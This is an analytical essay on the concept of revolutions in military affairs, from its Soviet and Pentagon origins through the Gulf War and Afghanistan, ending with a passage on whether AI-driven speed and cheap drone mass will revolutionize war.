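# Revolutions in military affairs, and whether AI is one

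## What is a revolution in military affairs, and where did the idea come from?

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a combined change in weapons, ways of fighting and military organization that makes older ways of fighting obsolete. Commonly cited examples include nuclear weapons and the German army's use of tanks, aircraft and radio in 1940. Soviet officers developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, the Pentagon took it up in the early 1990s, and strategists now use it to argue about how deeply artificial intelligence will change war.

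Most of that argument starts from a definition in *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 article by the American defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich in the magazine The National Interest. He says a military revolution happens when armed forces build new technologies into a significant number of their systems and combine them with new operational concepts and new organizations, in a way that "fundamentally alters the character and conduct of conflict". An operational concept is a military's idea of how its forces will fight together to reach a goal. The combination must bring a dramatic gain in effectiveness, "often an order of magnitude or greater" (tenfold or more).

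Krepinevich named four elements of a revolution in military affairs: technological change, systems development (turning a technology into equipment that units hold), operational innovation and organizational adaptation. He called each of them necessary and none sufficient. A change that lacks any one of them is therefore not a revolution, and an army that makes some progress on all four can still fall short if the gain in effectiveness does not follow.

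Military writers separate the character of war from its nature, a distinction they take from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. The nature of war is what all wars share: violence for political ends, passion and chance. Its character is how people fight in a given period. A revolution in Krepinevich's sense changes only the character of war, though he was not always careful about the wording. In *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), a Pentagon assessment that he wrote in 1992 and published ten years later, he said that railroads and rifled guns had transformed the "nature of warfare", by which he meant the way militaries organize, equip and employ their forces. In 1994 he repeated that explanation almost word for word but changed "nature" to "character".

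### Tanks, aircraft and radio between the world wars

Krepinevich's clearest example is the period between the world wars, because several armies had much the same equipment but only one used it to revolutionize land warfare. The technologies were better engines, better aircraft and radio, and the systems were large numbers of tanks and warplanes. All the powers that had fought in the First World War went on to develop tanks, airplanes and radios, as the defense analyst David Johnson pointed out in War on the Rocks.

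The Germans added the concept of massing their tanks, breaking through on a narrow front and driving on into the enemy's rear. Aircraft would do the work of artillery that could not keep up, and radio would let commanders near the front redirect the attack as it went. Much of this was borrowed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, Heinz Guderian, an infantry and communications officer who had moved into motor transport, studied the British theorists J.F.C. Fuller and B.H. Liddell Hart and promoted armored operations despite resistance within the German army.

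The fourth element was the panzer division, which put tanks, motorized infantry, artillery and engineers under one commander. Other armies fitted the tank into the organizations they already had. The French assigned many of their tanks to support infantry and move at its pace. According to Johnson, the conservative infantry and cavalry branches in the United States controlled mechanization and held it back. Germany conquered France in six weeks in 1940, although the British and French armored forces roughly matched the German ones in size and quality.

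Historians have since questioned this account. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Karl-Heinz Frieser found no settled blitzkrieg doctrine before 1940. He attributed the victory to a risky advance through the Ardennes, which commanders like Guderian took further than their superiors intended. Most German soldiers still marched on foot. Krepinevich partly concedes Frieser's point about doctrine, writing that it took the war to convince much of the German army. Frieser's objection weakens the case for the third element more than the fourth, because the panzer divisions and their radios existed before the campaign, whatever their commanders had planned to do with them.

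The elements need not arrive in order, either. *Transformation and Innovation*, a study of the American services in the 1920s and 1930s, credits war games at the Naval War College with producing a doctrine for aircraft carriers before the Navy had an operational carrier. Japan's navy also adapted to carrier warfare, with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's. Because both navies had adapted, neither gained the kind of dominance at sea that Germany had on land from 1939 to 1942.

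### From the Soviet General Staff to the Pentagon

Krepinevich took the idea, and at first the name, from Soviet military writers, the best known of whom was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984. The Soviet Union relied on numbers in Europe, with tank armies ready to attack in successive waves, and the United States was working on ways to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. Assault Breaker, an American program of the late 1970s, paired an airborne radar that could track vehicles far behind the lines with missiles that would scatter guided submunitions over them. If it worked, NATO could destroy the later waves with conventional weapons instead of the nuclear weapons it had expected to need. In May 1984 Ogarkov told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that systems of this kind could make conventional weapons at least an order of magnitude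 more destructive, the same measure Krepinevich later used.

Soviet writers called such a system a reconnaissance-strike complex. Sensors on satellites and aircraft find a target. A command network combines their reports, chooses a weapon and passes on the location, and a long-range precision weapon hits the target before it can move. Most of the parts already existed, and the gain would come from linking them. Krepinevich set out the Soviet theorists' conclusions for American readers. Front and rear would merge, and an attacker could hit all the important targets almost at once instead of one after another. Warning time would shrink so much that a defender who waited for the first blow might already have lost, so preemptive attack began to look like a form of defense. The theorists also expected a second stage, with lasers, particle beams and robotics.

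Andrew Marshall noticed these writings in the mid-to-late 1970s. He directed the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared American and foreign military power over the long run, from its founding in 1973 until 2015. In a foreword to the 1992 assessment, he recalled that the Americans were laying the groundwork for the revolution while the Soviets were "intellectualizing about it". He first saw the theory as a way to compete with the Soviet Union. Reconnaissance-strike complexes worried Moscow, so further American investment in them would worry Moscow more. This history is somewhat circular, because Soviet theorists were extrapolating from American programs, and American officials then took Soviet alarm as a sign that the programs mattered. One of those programs, Assault Breaker, never entered service as designed, though parts of it did.

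By December 1990, with Soviet power waning, Marshall wanted to know whether the Soviet theorists had been right. Krepinevich, then his military assistant, remembered discussing with him the following month how they might recognize a new "blitzkrieg". The office convened panels of experts, partly to give people a shared vocabulary, and Krepinevich circulated the result in July 1992. He agreed with the Soviets that a period of major change had begun, but even after the 1991 Gulf War he thought it was at a stage like the early 1920s, with perhaps another decade or two to run. One reason was that hardly anyone had written operational concepts for the new systems.

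The 1992 paper used the Soviet term "military-technical revolution" (MTR). Some readers put too much weight on "technical" and equated the revolution with equipment, so the Pentagon's analysts switched to "revolution in military affairs", which was also a Soviet phrase. Krepinevich came to prefer "military revolution", partly to avoid the Soviet associations and partly because historians already used it.

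The political scientist Dima Adamsky compared three countries in *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) and found that innovation followed a different sequence in each. The Soviets started with a theory but could not build the weapons it described. The Americans built the weapons first and developed a theory late. Robert Tomes (2004), in *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*, dates the American burst of innovation to 1973–1986, so it had ended before Marshall commissioned his assessment. The Israelis fought first and did not work out a general theory of what they had done until the 1990s, although in June 1982 their air force had used drones, jamming and precision weapons together to destroy most of Syria's air-defense missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley.

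Adamsky's explanation is cultural. Soviet officers learned to think in large systems and to treat forecasting future war as a science, American officers tended to treat war as a set of engineering problems, and Israeli officers prized improvisation and distrusted theory. A simpler explanation accounts for the Soviet case about as well, which is that the General Staff feared an enemy weapon and theory cost less than microelectronics. It explains the Israeli case less well, because the Israelis had the weapons and the combat experience and still wrote little.

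Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of Marshall's office, the Office of Net Assessment, on March 13, 2025. Tony Bertuca (2025) reported the same day, in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, that the stated intent was to "rebuild it". The office had only a dozen or so staff and a research budget of about $20 million at the time, according to Krepinevich in *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*. Hegseth later restored it with a smaller budget, according to the reference article *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites a *Washington Post* report of October 2025. But a list of key officials from July 2026 (Department of Defense, 2026) puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both sources can be right if the office survives without a director of the old rank.

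### The historians' older debate

Historians had been arguing about military revolutions since January 1955, when Michael Roberts gave an inaugural lecture in Belfast on European warfare between 1560 and 1660. Steven Leonard retraces the argument in *Inevitable Evolutions* (2001), a US Army monograph. Roberts began with a small tactical problem, the slow loading of muskets. The Dutch commander Maurice of Nassau and the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus drew up their men in long thin lines so that one rank could fire while the others reloaded. Men could do this under fire only after a great deal of drill. This favored permanent, trained troops over men hired for a season, and armies grew, by as much as ten times between 1500 and 1700. Rulers needed taxes to pay for these armies and officials to collect the taxes, which in Roberts's account led to the centralized modern state.

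In 1976 Geoffrey Parker disputed the first link, the new tactics. He doubted that they were so superior, because a Spanish army of the old type had destroyed the Swedes at Nördlingen in 1634. He argued that armies grew because of the artillery fortress instead. Italian engineers had developed these fortresses, with low, thick walls and projecting bastions, in response to siege cannon. Taking one could require months or years, and rulers needed larger armies both to besiege them and to garrison them. Parker later extended his argument over several centuries to help explain Europe's conquests overseas.

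That stretch invited the objection that a change lasting three or four hundred years is not a revolution. Jeremy Black also argued that Parker had reversed cause and effect, since stronger states had made the larger armies possible. Clifford Rogers tried to rescue the idea by proposing a series of separate revolutions, including ones in infantry, artillery and fortification. He borrowed the term punctuated equilibrium from biology, where it describes short bursts of change that interrupt long periods of stability. Krepinevich based the early part of his own list on this work.

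However, he left out most of the politics in Roberts's account. Leonard complained in 2001 that the modern debate had become "force-centric" and had lost sight of society and the state. *The Dynamics of Military Revolution*, edited by MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray and published the same year, covers both scales by separating two kinds of change. It reserves "military revolution" for upheavals that remake states and societies along with their armies, and it counts five: the making of the modern state in the seventeenth century, the French Revolution, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War and nuclear weapons. Nobody directs these upheavals, and governments can at best survive and adapt. Revolutions in military affairs, such as the German armored force of 1940, are smaller. Military organizations can bring them about on purpose by combining tactics, organization, doctrine and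 technology around a new idea of how to fight. Krepinevich's list mixes the two kinds, including both Napoleon's mass armies, which depended on a political revolution, and a new design for fortress walls.

### Size of change or sudden recognition?

Krepinevich counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. The dates below come from his 1994 account.

| Revolution | What changed | When |
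|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Archers and pikemen displaced heavy cavalry | First half of the 1300s |
| Artillery | Siege cannon broke city walls | Cannon common from about the 1320s, decisive from the 1420s |
| Sail and shot | Sailing ships with heavy guns replaced galleys | 1494–1650 |
| Fortress | Low, thick, bastioned walls resisted cannon | 1500s |
| Gunpowder | Musketeers fired in long lines | 1550s to the Thirty Years' War |
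| Napoleonic | Mass armies moved in self-sufficient divisions | Late 1700s to early 1800s |
| Land warfare | Railroads, telegraphs and rifled guns | Mid-1800s, mature by the First World War |
| Naval | Steam, metal hulls and long-range guns | 1840s to 1906 |
| Interwar | Tanks, carriers, bombers, radio and radar | About 1918–1939 |
| Nuclear | Atomic warheads on ballistic missiles | About 15 years in the mid-1900s |

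The spans run from fifteen years to more than a hundred and fifty, and some of the dating is loose. Krepinevich dates the galley's "death knell" to the battle of Preveza, which he describes as a Venetian victory over the Turks, but the Ottomans won that battle, in 1538. He also changed the boundaries between revolutions. In 1992 he treated the machine gun, the airplane, the submarine and the dreadnought as one separate revolution. Two years later he placed the machine gun in the maturing of the land warfare revolution and the dreadnought in a naval one.

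He expected the objection that slow change is just evolution, and answered it in two ways. In 1992 he wrote that "the magnitude of the change itself" is what makes it revolutionary. In 1994 he wrote that the revolution lies in recognizing, over a fairly short period, that the character of conflict has changed dramatically. He compared this to water, which cools gradually but turns to ice at 32 degrees Fahrenheit.

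Neither answer gives a usable test on its own. Measuring the size of a change requires a scale, but Krepinevich also holds that a revolution overturns the accepted measures of military effectiveness. A count of tanks in May 1940, for example, would have shown the two sides to be nearly even. He doesn't calculate the gain in effectiveness for any of his ten cases. The closest he comes is citing an Italian observer's remark that artillery could do in a few hours what had once taken days.

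Using recognition as the test has a further difficulty, because people can recognize a revolution late or believe in one that never arrives. Nearly everyone saw at once that nuclear weapons had changed war. But American Civil War generals took years to see what rifled guns had done to Napoleonic tactics, and the French army did not respond in time even after watching Germany overrun Poland. If a revolution requires recognition, then rifles changed nothing fundamental until the generals noticed, but the casualties before then suggest otherwise.

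The four elements make a better test, because an observer can look for each one before knowing whether a revolution has happened. Armies publish doctrine, and new formations have names and budgets. Krepinevich's history also shows that some apparent signs of a revolution are unreliable. A great war is not necessary, since navies moved from wood and sail to steel and turbines in peacetime. The technology often starts in civilian hands, as when early gun founders adapted a method for casting church bells. A revolution need not be expensive, because archers cost far less than armored horsemen. The pioneer's lead also doesn't last long. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and by 1910 German shipbuilding had offset part of the advantage.

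Krepinevich's definition is hard to apply before a revolution is complete. In November 1917, at Cambrai, the British attacked with nearly five hundred tanks, supported by aircraft and wireless, and broke the German line on a twelve-kilometer front within hours. They had made no plans to exploit a breakthrough that fast. Someone applying the definition in 1925 would have found the technology, early versions of the systems, and a few theorists with a concept, such as Fuller, but no army organized to carry it out. The revolution had not yet happened, and the observer could not have used the definition to tell whether one was coming.

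## Did the revolution announced in the 1990s happen?

The 1991 Gulf War persuaded many people that a revolution in military affairs had begun. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out with almost six weeks of bombing and about 100 hours of ground fighting. Stealth aircraft and guided bombs crippled Iraq's air defenses and damaged its command network. Satellite navigation let American armored divisions cross a desert with few landmarks to reach the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops.

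In *Victory Misunderstood*, the American political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) counted 240 deaths among the 795,000 coalition troops in the Gulf War, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, a famously one-sided victory, was more than ten times higher. The best published forecast of coalition losses was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Krepinevich's definition requires a roughly tenfold gain, so the war seemed to provide the measurement that his historical cases lacked.

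In *The New Military Revolution*, Echevarria and Shaw (1992), two Army captains who taught history at West Point, made an early case for a revolution. Comparing the Gulf War with the changes that Michael Roberts had found in early modern Europe, they argued that an army could now strike throughout the enemy's depth at once, and that a government could cripple a country's bridges and power stations without first destroying its army or occupying its land. They acknowledged the objections that B-52 bombers from the 1950s had done important work, that Iraq's Scud missile launchers had escaped the most advanced sensors, and that the coalition's flanking move resembled Robert E. Lee's at Chancellorsville in 1863. They answered that old and new methods always overlap during a revolution. That is true, but it makes it hard to say what evidence would count against a revolution.

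### Seeing first, with a smaller force

Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1994 to 1996, became the revolution's best-known advocate in uniform. His article "The American Revolution in Military Affairs" (JFQ, 1995) described a "system of systems" that would link sensors and precision weapons across a whole theater of war. It was an American version of the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, and the services already owned or had ordered most of the parts.

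In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, who worked for the Joint Staff, developed a broader theory called network-centric warfare. In their theory, every ship, aircraft and vehicle shares what it detects over a common network, so each can fire at targets that others have found. Neighboring units can coordinate without waiting for orders, and the whole force can act again before the enemy has understood its last move. It can also concentrate its fire from scattered positions instead of gathering troops in one place, where they would make a good target. If most shots hit and few enemies live to return fire, the force can manage with fewer troops, less armor and less ammunition.

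Some evidence supported the early steps of this argument. In US Air Force trials in the 1990s, F-15 pilots who shared radar data over a system called Link 16 shot down about two and a half times as many opponents for each loss as pilots who had only voice radio. But the idea is easiest to make work in the air, where aircraft have little to hide behind.

The promise of doing more with less also suited the politics of the decade, because several administrations were cutting the military after the Cold War. James Wirtz (2025) points out in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* that a smaller military made the revolution more attractive, although the revolution never made the military cheaper.

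### Transformation in Afghanistan and Iraq

Donald Rumsfeld, who became defense secretary in 2001, made the idea official policy under the name Transformation and put Cebrowski in charge of a new Office of Force Transformation. The Army was already planning Future Combat Systems, a family of vehicles much lighter than its tanks. Their crews would depend on the network to find and kill enemies before those enemies could shoot.

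The war in Afghanistan that autumn looked like a success for this approach. Small teams of American special forces directed guided bombs onto Taliban positions while the Northern Alliance, a coalition of Afghan militias, advanced on the ground. The Taliban had held off the Alliance for six years but lost every major city in about two months. President George W. Bush said the campaign had taught more about the military's future than "a decade of blue ribbon panels". But Rumsfeld himself doubted that the United States would "run around with a cookie mold and repeat this". *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle, 2002) lists Cebrowski and Krepinevich among the other doubters.

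In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with a ground force less than half the size of the one that had freed Kuwait, and took Baghdad in three weeks. Insurgents then hid among civilians and attacked the occupiers with roadside bombs. Precision weapons were of limited use because sensors could not tell the insurgents from their neighbors, and in 2007 President Bush sent roughly 30,000 more troops. Two years later Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles of Future Combat Systems, partly because he doubted that better information could make up for thinner armor in close fighting. In Afghanistan the Taliban regrouped and, in August 2021, retook Kabul.

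Advocates can fairly reply that they had promised quick victories over armies, and both invasions delivered them. But Transformation also covered how many troops to keep and send, and occupying a country of some 25 million people takes more soldiers than defeating its army, no matter how good their surveillance is.

### Biddle's modern system

Biddle's objection applies even to the quick victories. He thinks believers in the revolution misunderstood how armies had already survived modern weapons for most of a century. *Transformation*, a review by the Ashbrook Center, an American educational institute, summarizes the book that sets out his general theory. In its summary, firepower has been growing more lethal since at least 1900, and new technology since 1914 has only increased the range at which exposed troops die.

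Armies had found an answer by 1918, which Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers use the ground for cover, which stops bullets, and for concealment, which keeps the enemy from seeing them. They spread out so that one shell kills few of them. When some move, others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Small units choose their own routes instead of advancing in a line, and infantry, tanks, artillery and engineers protect one another's weak points. On a larger scale, defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves, and attackers mass at one place while staying thin elsewhere.

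All this is force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons rather than how many it has or how advanced they are. It is hard to do because junior leaders need long training and the freedom to make decisions, and a government that fears a coup may not want officers like that.

Iraq's army did very little of this in 1991. On February 26, in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting, three troops (companies) of an American armored cavalry regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade. One troop, under Captain H.R. McMaster, destroyed 69 armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. The three together destroyed 113 and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis fought back and later counterattacked, but they had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The Americans could aim at the piles, which did almost nothing to stop a shell. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews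 had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, and the outposts in front of the brigade sent no warning, so many crews were probably out of their tanks when the attack began.

Researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Army had reconstructed the battle minute by minute from surveys of the ground and interviews with participants. Biddle used this reconstruction to simulate the battle in Janus, an Army computer model that tracks individual weapons, while changing a few conditions at a time. He could correct either Iraqi mistake, or take away the Americans' control of the air or their thermal sights, which detect heat through dust and darkness. The simulated Americans had 68 armored vehicles.

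| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed positions, no warning | All (as in the real battle) | 2 |
| Exposed positions only | All | About 2 |
| No warning only | All | 5 |
| Neither | All | Almost 50 |
| Exposed positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Exposed positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Exposed positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air control | 40 |
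| Exposed positions, no warning | All, but in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Against defenders who made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles despite having every technological advantage. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its crew sees something to shoot at. In a sandstorm Iraqi crews could see only a short distance, so their tanks stayed hidden until the Americans were close, and the Americans' thermal sights helped little. Technology still mattered a great deal. When the Iraqis made both mistakes, taking away thermal sights and air control raised American losses from 2 to 40. Biddle concluded that the tiny loss rate required a combination of advanced weapons, skilled attackers and a clumsy defense.

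A believer in the revolution could argue from the same table that, because correcting one mistake barely helped the Iraqis, the new weapons would crush any army that was less than nearly perfect, and most armies fall short of that. The table also understates how skilled an army would need to be. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997), a reply to critics, explains that Janus gives troops American-level skill except where the user adds an error, so the row with neither mistake amounts to American-quality soldiers in Iraqi tanks. Biddle does not dispute that technology puts weak armies at a severe disadvantage. He thinks it widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes much less about a war between two skilled ones.

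One of those critics, Daryl Press, argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, American tanks won at close range, where their sights gave them less of an advantage. Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks together scored between four and eleven hits at point-blank range, so the battle did not test a skilled defense. Biddle's replies are persuasive, but his own evidence has a similar gap. No Iraqi unit fought well in 1991, so the most important row of the table has no counterpart in the actual war. The closest equivalent is the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, where a practiced opposing force with simulated Soviet-made tanks nearly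 always beat visiting American units in M1s.

### Operation Anaconda

Afghanistan filled some of that gap, because the same American aircraft bombed two enemies of very different skill within a few months. Biddle drew on 46 interviews with participants and a visit to the battlefields. In October 2001, Afghan Taliban fighters stood on ridgelines and came out to look at bomb craters, and special forces could spot their positions from as far as eight to ten kilometers away. Al Qaeda's foreign fighters were better trained. At Bai Beche on November 5, enough of them had survived in their trenches through more than two days of heavy bombing to stop the Northern Alliance's first assault.

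Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, was the best test of surveillance. Before their troops went in, American commanders pointed every available sensor at a mountain battlefield of about ten by ten kilometers. They found fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions that the fighting eventually revealed. Most of the fire on American troops, eight of whom died in the operation, came from positions they had not known about. On one hill, five craters from 2,000-pound guided bombs surrounded a command post whose defenders fought on until infantry overran them.

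Al Qaeda did lose these battles, and Biddle grants that precision bombing was very lethal and crucial to the result. But he argues that someone still had to advance on the ground, to make hidden defenders reveal themselves and to finish off the survivors. The Northern Alliance was good enough to do that against most of its enemies. Four months before the invasion of Iraq, Biddle warned that the Iraqi opposition was not good enough, and that the United States would probably need a large army of its own there. The weakness of his argument is that it depends on how well sensors work. The evidence from Anaconda reflects the sensors of 2002, and better ones could in principle find the defenders that those missed.

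Biddle's theory leads to a testable prediction that any new weapon should cause heavy losses among exposed troops and much smaller losses among troops who use the modern system. If both groups began dying at the same rate, that would be evidence against the theory. Biddle has since applied it to drones in Ukraine.

### Gray on politics and adaptation

In *The Changing Nature of Warfare?* (1996), the strategist Colin Gray focused more on politics than on tactics. According to Wirtz, Gray accepted that information technology might change the character of war, but he thought its advocates were planning for a better version of Desert Storm while many observers expected insurgencies and other small wars. Finding and hitting targets quickly might have only a minor role in such wars. Gray was writing five years before the attacks of September 11, and the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan confirmed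 his view.

Gray also expected any advantage in conventional war to fade. A method that works may later fail because its success leads enemies to adapt. Weapons also spread, and information technology spreads especially fast because private companies develop so much of it. A force that depends on a constant flow of data is also vulnerable to interruptions.

Opponents found some countermeasures quickly. By October 22, 2001, about two weeks into the bombing of Afghanistan, the Taliban were smearing mud on their vehicles to hide them. The following summer, the Pentagon tested its Transformation concepts in an exercise called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sent orders by motorcycle courier so that there were no radio messages to intercept. He sank sixteen American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organizers then returned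 the ships to the simulation and continued the exercise.

However, countermeasures eventually appeared against the tank as well, and nobody concludes from this that armored warfare changed nothing. Adaptation limits how long a revolution gives one side an advantage, but it does not show that there was no revolution. Gray later came to much the same view. In *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, Gray (2006) defined a revolution in military affairs simply as a radical change in the character or conduct of war, and found the idea useful on balance. He still held that effective countermeasures are always found in the end, and that the value of a military advantage depends on the political setting.

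### What survived

Defenders of the revolution have two good replies to Biddle and Gray. One is that precision strike did spread. Guided weapons made up about 8 percent of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in 1991 and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States built a working reconnaissance-strike complex, and Wirtz notes that what once looked revolutionary now seems rather mundane. One would expect that of a successful revolution, since tanks and aircraft carriers became ordinary too.

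The other reply is that Krepinevich never treated technology as enough. He held that a revolution requires all four elements of his framework, including new concepts and new organizations, so Biddle's finding that weapons fail in unskilled hands does not contradict him. This defends Krepinevich better than it defends Transformation, whose planners counted on information to replace troops and armor.

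Krepinevich and Biddle disagree about what became obsolete. Krepinevich's definition requires older ways of fighting to lose their value, but Biddle found that digging in, posting lookouts and coordinating different arms had become more valuable. In the 1990s some advocates wanted to phase out heavy ground forces, nonstealthy aircraft and carrier groups as "sunset systems". Thirty years later the United States still relies on all of them. Precision weapons, in my view, revolutionized air attack, at least by Gray's looser definition, but land warfare did not change in the way that Owens and Rumsfeld expected.

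### Judging from a lopsided war

Much of the mistake came from how people explained the victory of 1991. Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, credited weapons, technology, training, good troops and help from the host nation. John Mueller notes in *The Perfect Enemy* that Schwarzkopf left out the Iraqis entirely, and considers this omission common among American analysts. According to *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, later air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the belief that the United States could get its way largely from the air, even though sizable local forces were fighting on the ground in both places.

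A lopsided war is poor evidence of a revolution because the winner's technology and the loser's mistakes both affect every battle, and the result alone cannot separate their effects. Gray warned that even combat may not reveal whether a revolution has occurred if the odds heavily favor one side. More victories over equally weak opponents do not help much. Biddle learned more by varying Iraqi skill in a simulation and by comparing the Afghan Taliban with al Qaeda under the same bombing. A new weapon's results against a competent enemy that has had time to adapt to it are better evidence than many easy wins.

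## Why do strategists disagree about whether AI will revolutionize war?

Strategists who expect AI to revolutionize war usually give one of two reasons. Some think machines will make decisions faster than people can follow, and others think AI will make accurate weapons cheap enough to use in huge numbers. Doubters accept parts of both arguments but reply that AI needs reliable data and clear goals, which are hard to get in war.

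### War at machine speed

In July 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. Hyperwar is war in which AI makes most decisions too fast for people to take part in each one. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the scenes the two men imagined, in which swarms of autonomous weapons maneuver, look for weak points and attack without waiting for people. Allen and Husain expect "the minimization of human decision-making" in the great majority of the processes war requires.

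Their argument relies on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the American fighter pilot John Boyd's model of combat. The side that finishes its cycle first gains the same head start that network-centric warfare had promised, but in hyperwar machines make most of the decisions. NSI (2021), summarizing a talk by the two men, reports that they thought the whole cycle could shrink to almost no time and that autonomous weapons might make it harder to separate the character of war from its nature. Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, had said in 2018 that AI made him question his belief that the nature of war never changes.

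Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a similar idea the "battlefield singularity", a term he took from Chinese military writers. It means the point at which combat moves too fast for people to keep up, so militaries must hand control to machines. They could reach it without wanting to if one side automates a decision to gain a few seconds, its rival does the same to avoid falling behind, and neither can safely go back. Scharre compares this to automated stock trading. In May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped cut the value of American shares by almost a tenth within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading when that happens, which no one can do in a war.

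Both theories assume that human decision time is the bottleneck, which is true only when everything else happens quickly. A warship may have well under a minute to stop a supersonic missile that has just come over the horizon, and navies have had guns that can fire at such missiles automatically since about 1980. Cyberattacks, jamming and close air combat can be as fast. Ground campaigns are usually slower. If a brigade's staff needs six hours to plan a move that takes three days, a machine that planned instantly would save less than a tenth of the time. Strikes on mobile missile launchers fall in between. If approval takes fifteen of the twenty minutes between detection and impact, automating it would cut the delay by three-quarters, and the strike might hit the launcher before it moves.

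A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, a force works through its prepared targets and demands more. AI can help a great deal in supplying them, but a longer list does not help a commander decide which targets are worth hitting. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that speed is easy to measure and the quality of a decision is not. It is much harder for an analyst to check whether software has proposed a good plan than whether it has correctly identified a tank.

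Speed can also make mistakes worse. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen. The crews had little time to question the system's output. Hyperwar is a plausible description of missile defense and cyber operations, but Allen and Husain have not shown that a whole war would speed up as much.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, focuses more on how machines make decisions than on their speed. In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), he argued that human strategy grew out of evolved psychology, including fear, anger, loyalty and a sense of what other people are thinking, and that machines without that history would make different choices. In a small example from 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, partly by taking head-on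 gun shots that safety rules forbid pilots to practice. The program also had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real pilot has.

Payne wrote when the best-known AI systems had learned by playing games. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and may have picked up human habits of strategy from it. Evidence about how AI agents behave with one another is still messy. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) starts from Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, but some of the supposed agents there turned out to be people.

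### Many cheap aircraft against a few good ones

The best-developed argument about mass is in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published in January 2026 by RAND, an American research institute. Burdette and six co-authors assumed that AI removes human intelligence as a limit on what militaries can do, and asked how this would affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense.

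A RAND team favors quantity. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the term "precise mass" for cheap, accurate weapons in very large numbers. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND team estimated that a Chinese J-20 with a pilot would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. A robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or training flights, and a military can store it for years like a missile.

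ScienceBlog illustrates the argument with a battle between 300 fighters and 950 cheap drones, in which each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone. The result depends on which of two equations describes the fighting. Both come from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked on them during the First World War.

Lanchester's square law assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at any enemy and moves on to a new target as soon as it destroys one. If A fighters each destroy drones at rate a, and B drones each destroy fighters at rate b, then the drones' losses per minute are aA and the fighters' losses are bB. So the difference between aA² and bB² stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger of the two wins. The numbers are squared because a bigger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it takes over more aircraft.

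The linear law compares aA with bB, without squaring the numbers. It applies when aircraft fight a series of one-on-one duels, so the extra drones have to wait. It also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area. A bigger force then fires more shots but gives the enemy more to hit, and the two effects cancel out.

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 300 fighters, each worth nine drones | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 9 × 300 = 2,700 |
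| 950 drones | 950² = 902,500 | 950 |
| Winner | Drones | Fighters |
| Survivors | About 304 drones | About 194 fighters |
| Effectiveness at which the fighters would break even | About 10 | About 3.2 |

ScienceBlog says the fighters kill nine aircraft for every one they lose, and that the drones win "every time". Those claims contradict each other. If the fighters kept up a nine-to-one exchange, as under the linear law, 300 of them could destroy 2,700 drones, and the fighters would win. Under the square law, the nine means that each fighter kills nine times as fast as each drone, and the drones lose only about two aircraft for each fighter they destroy.

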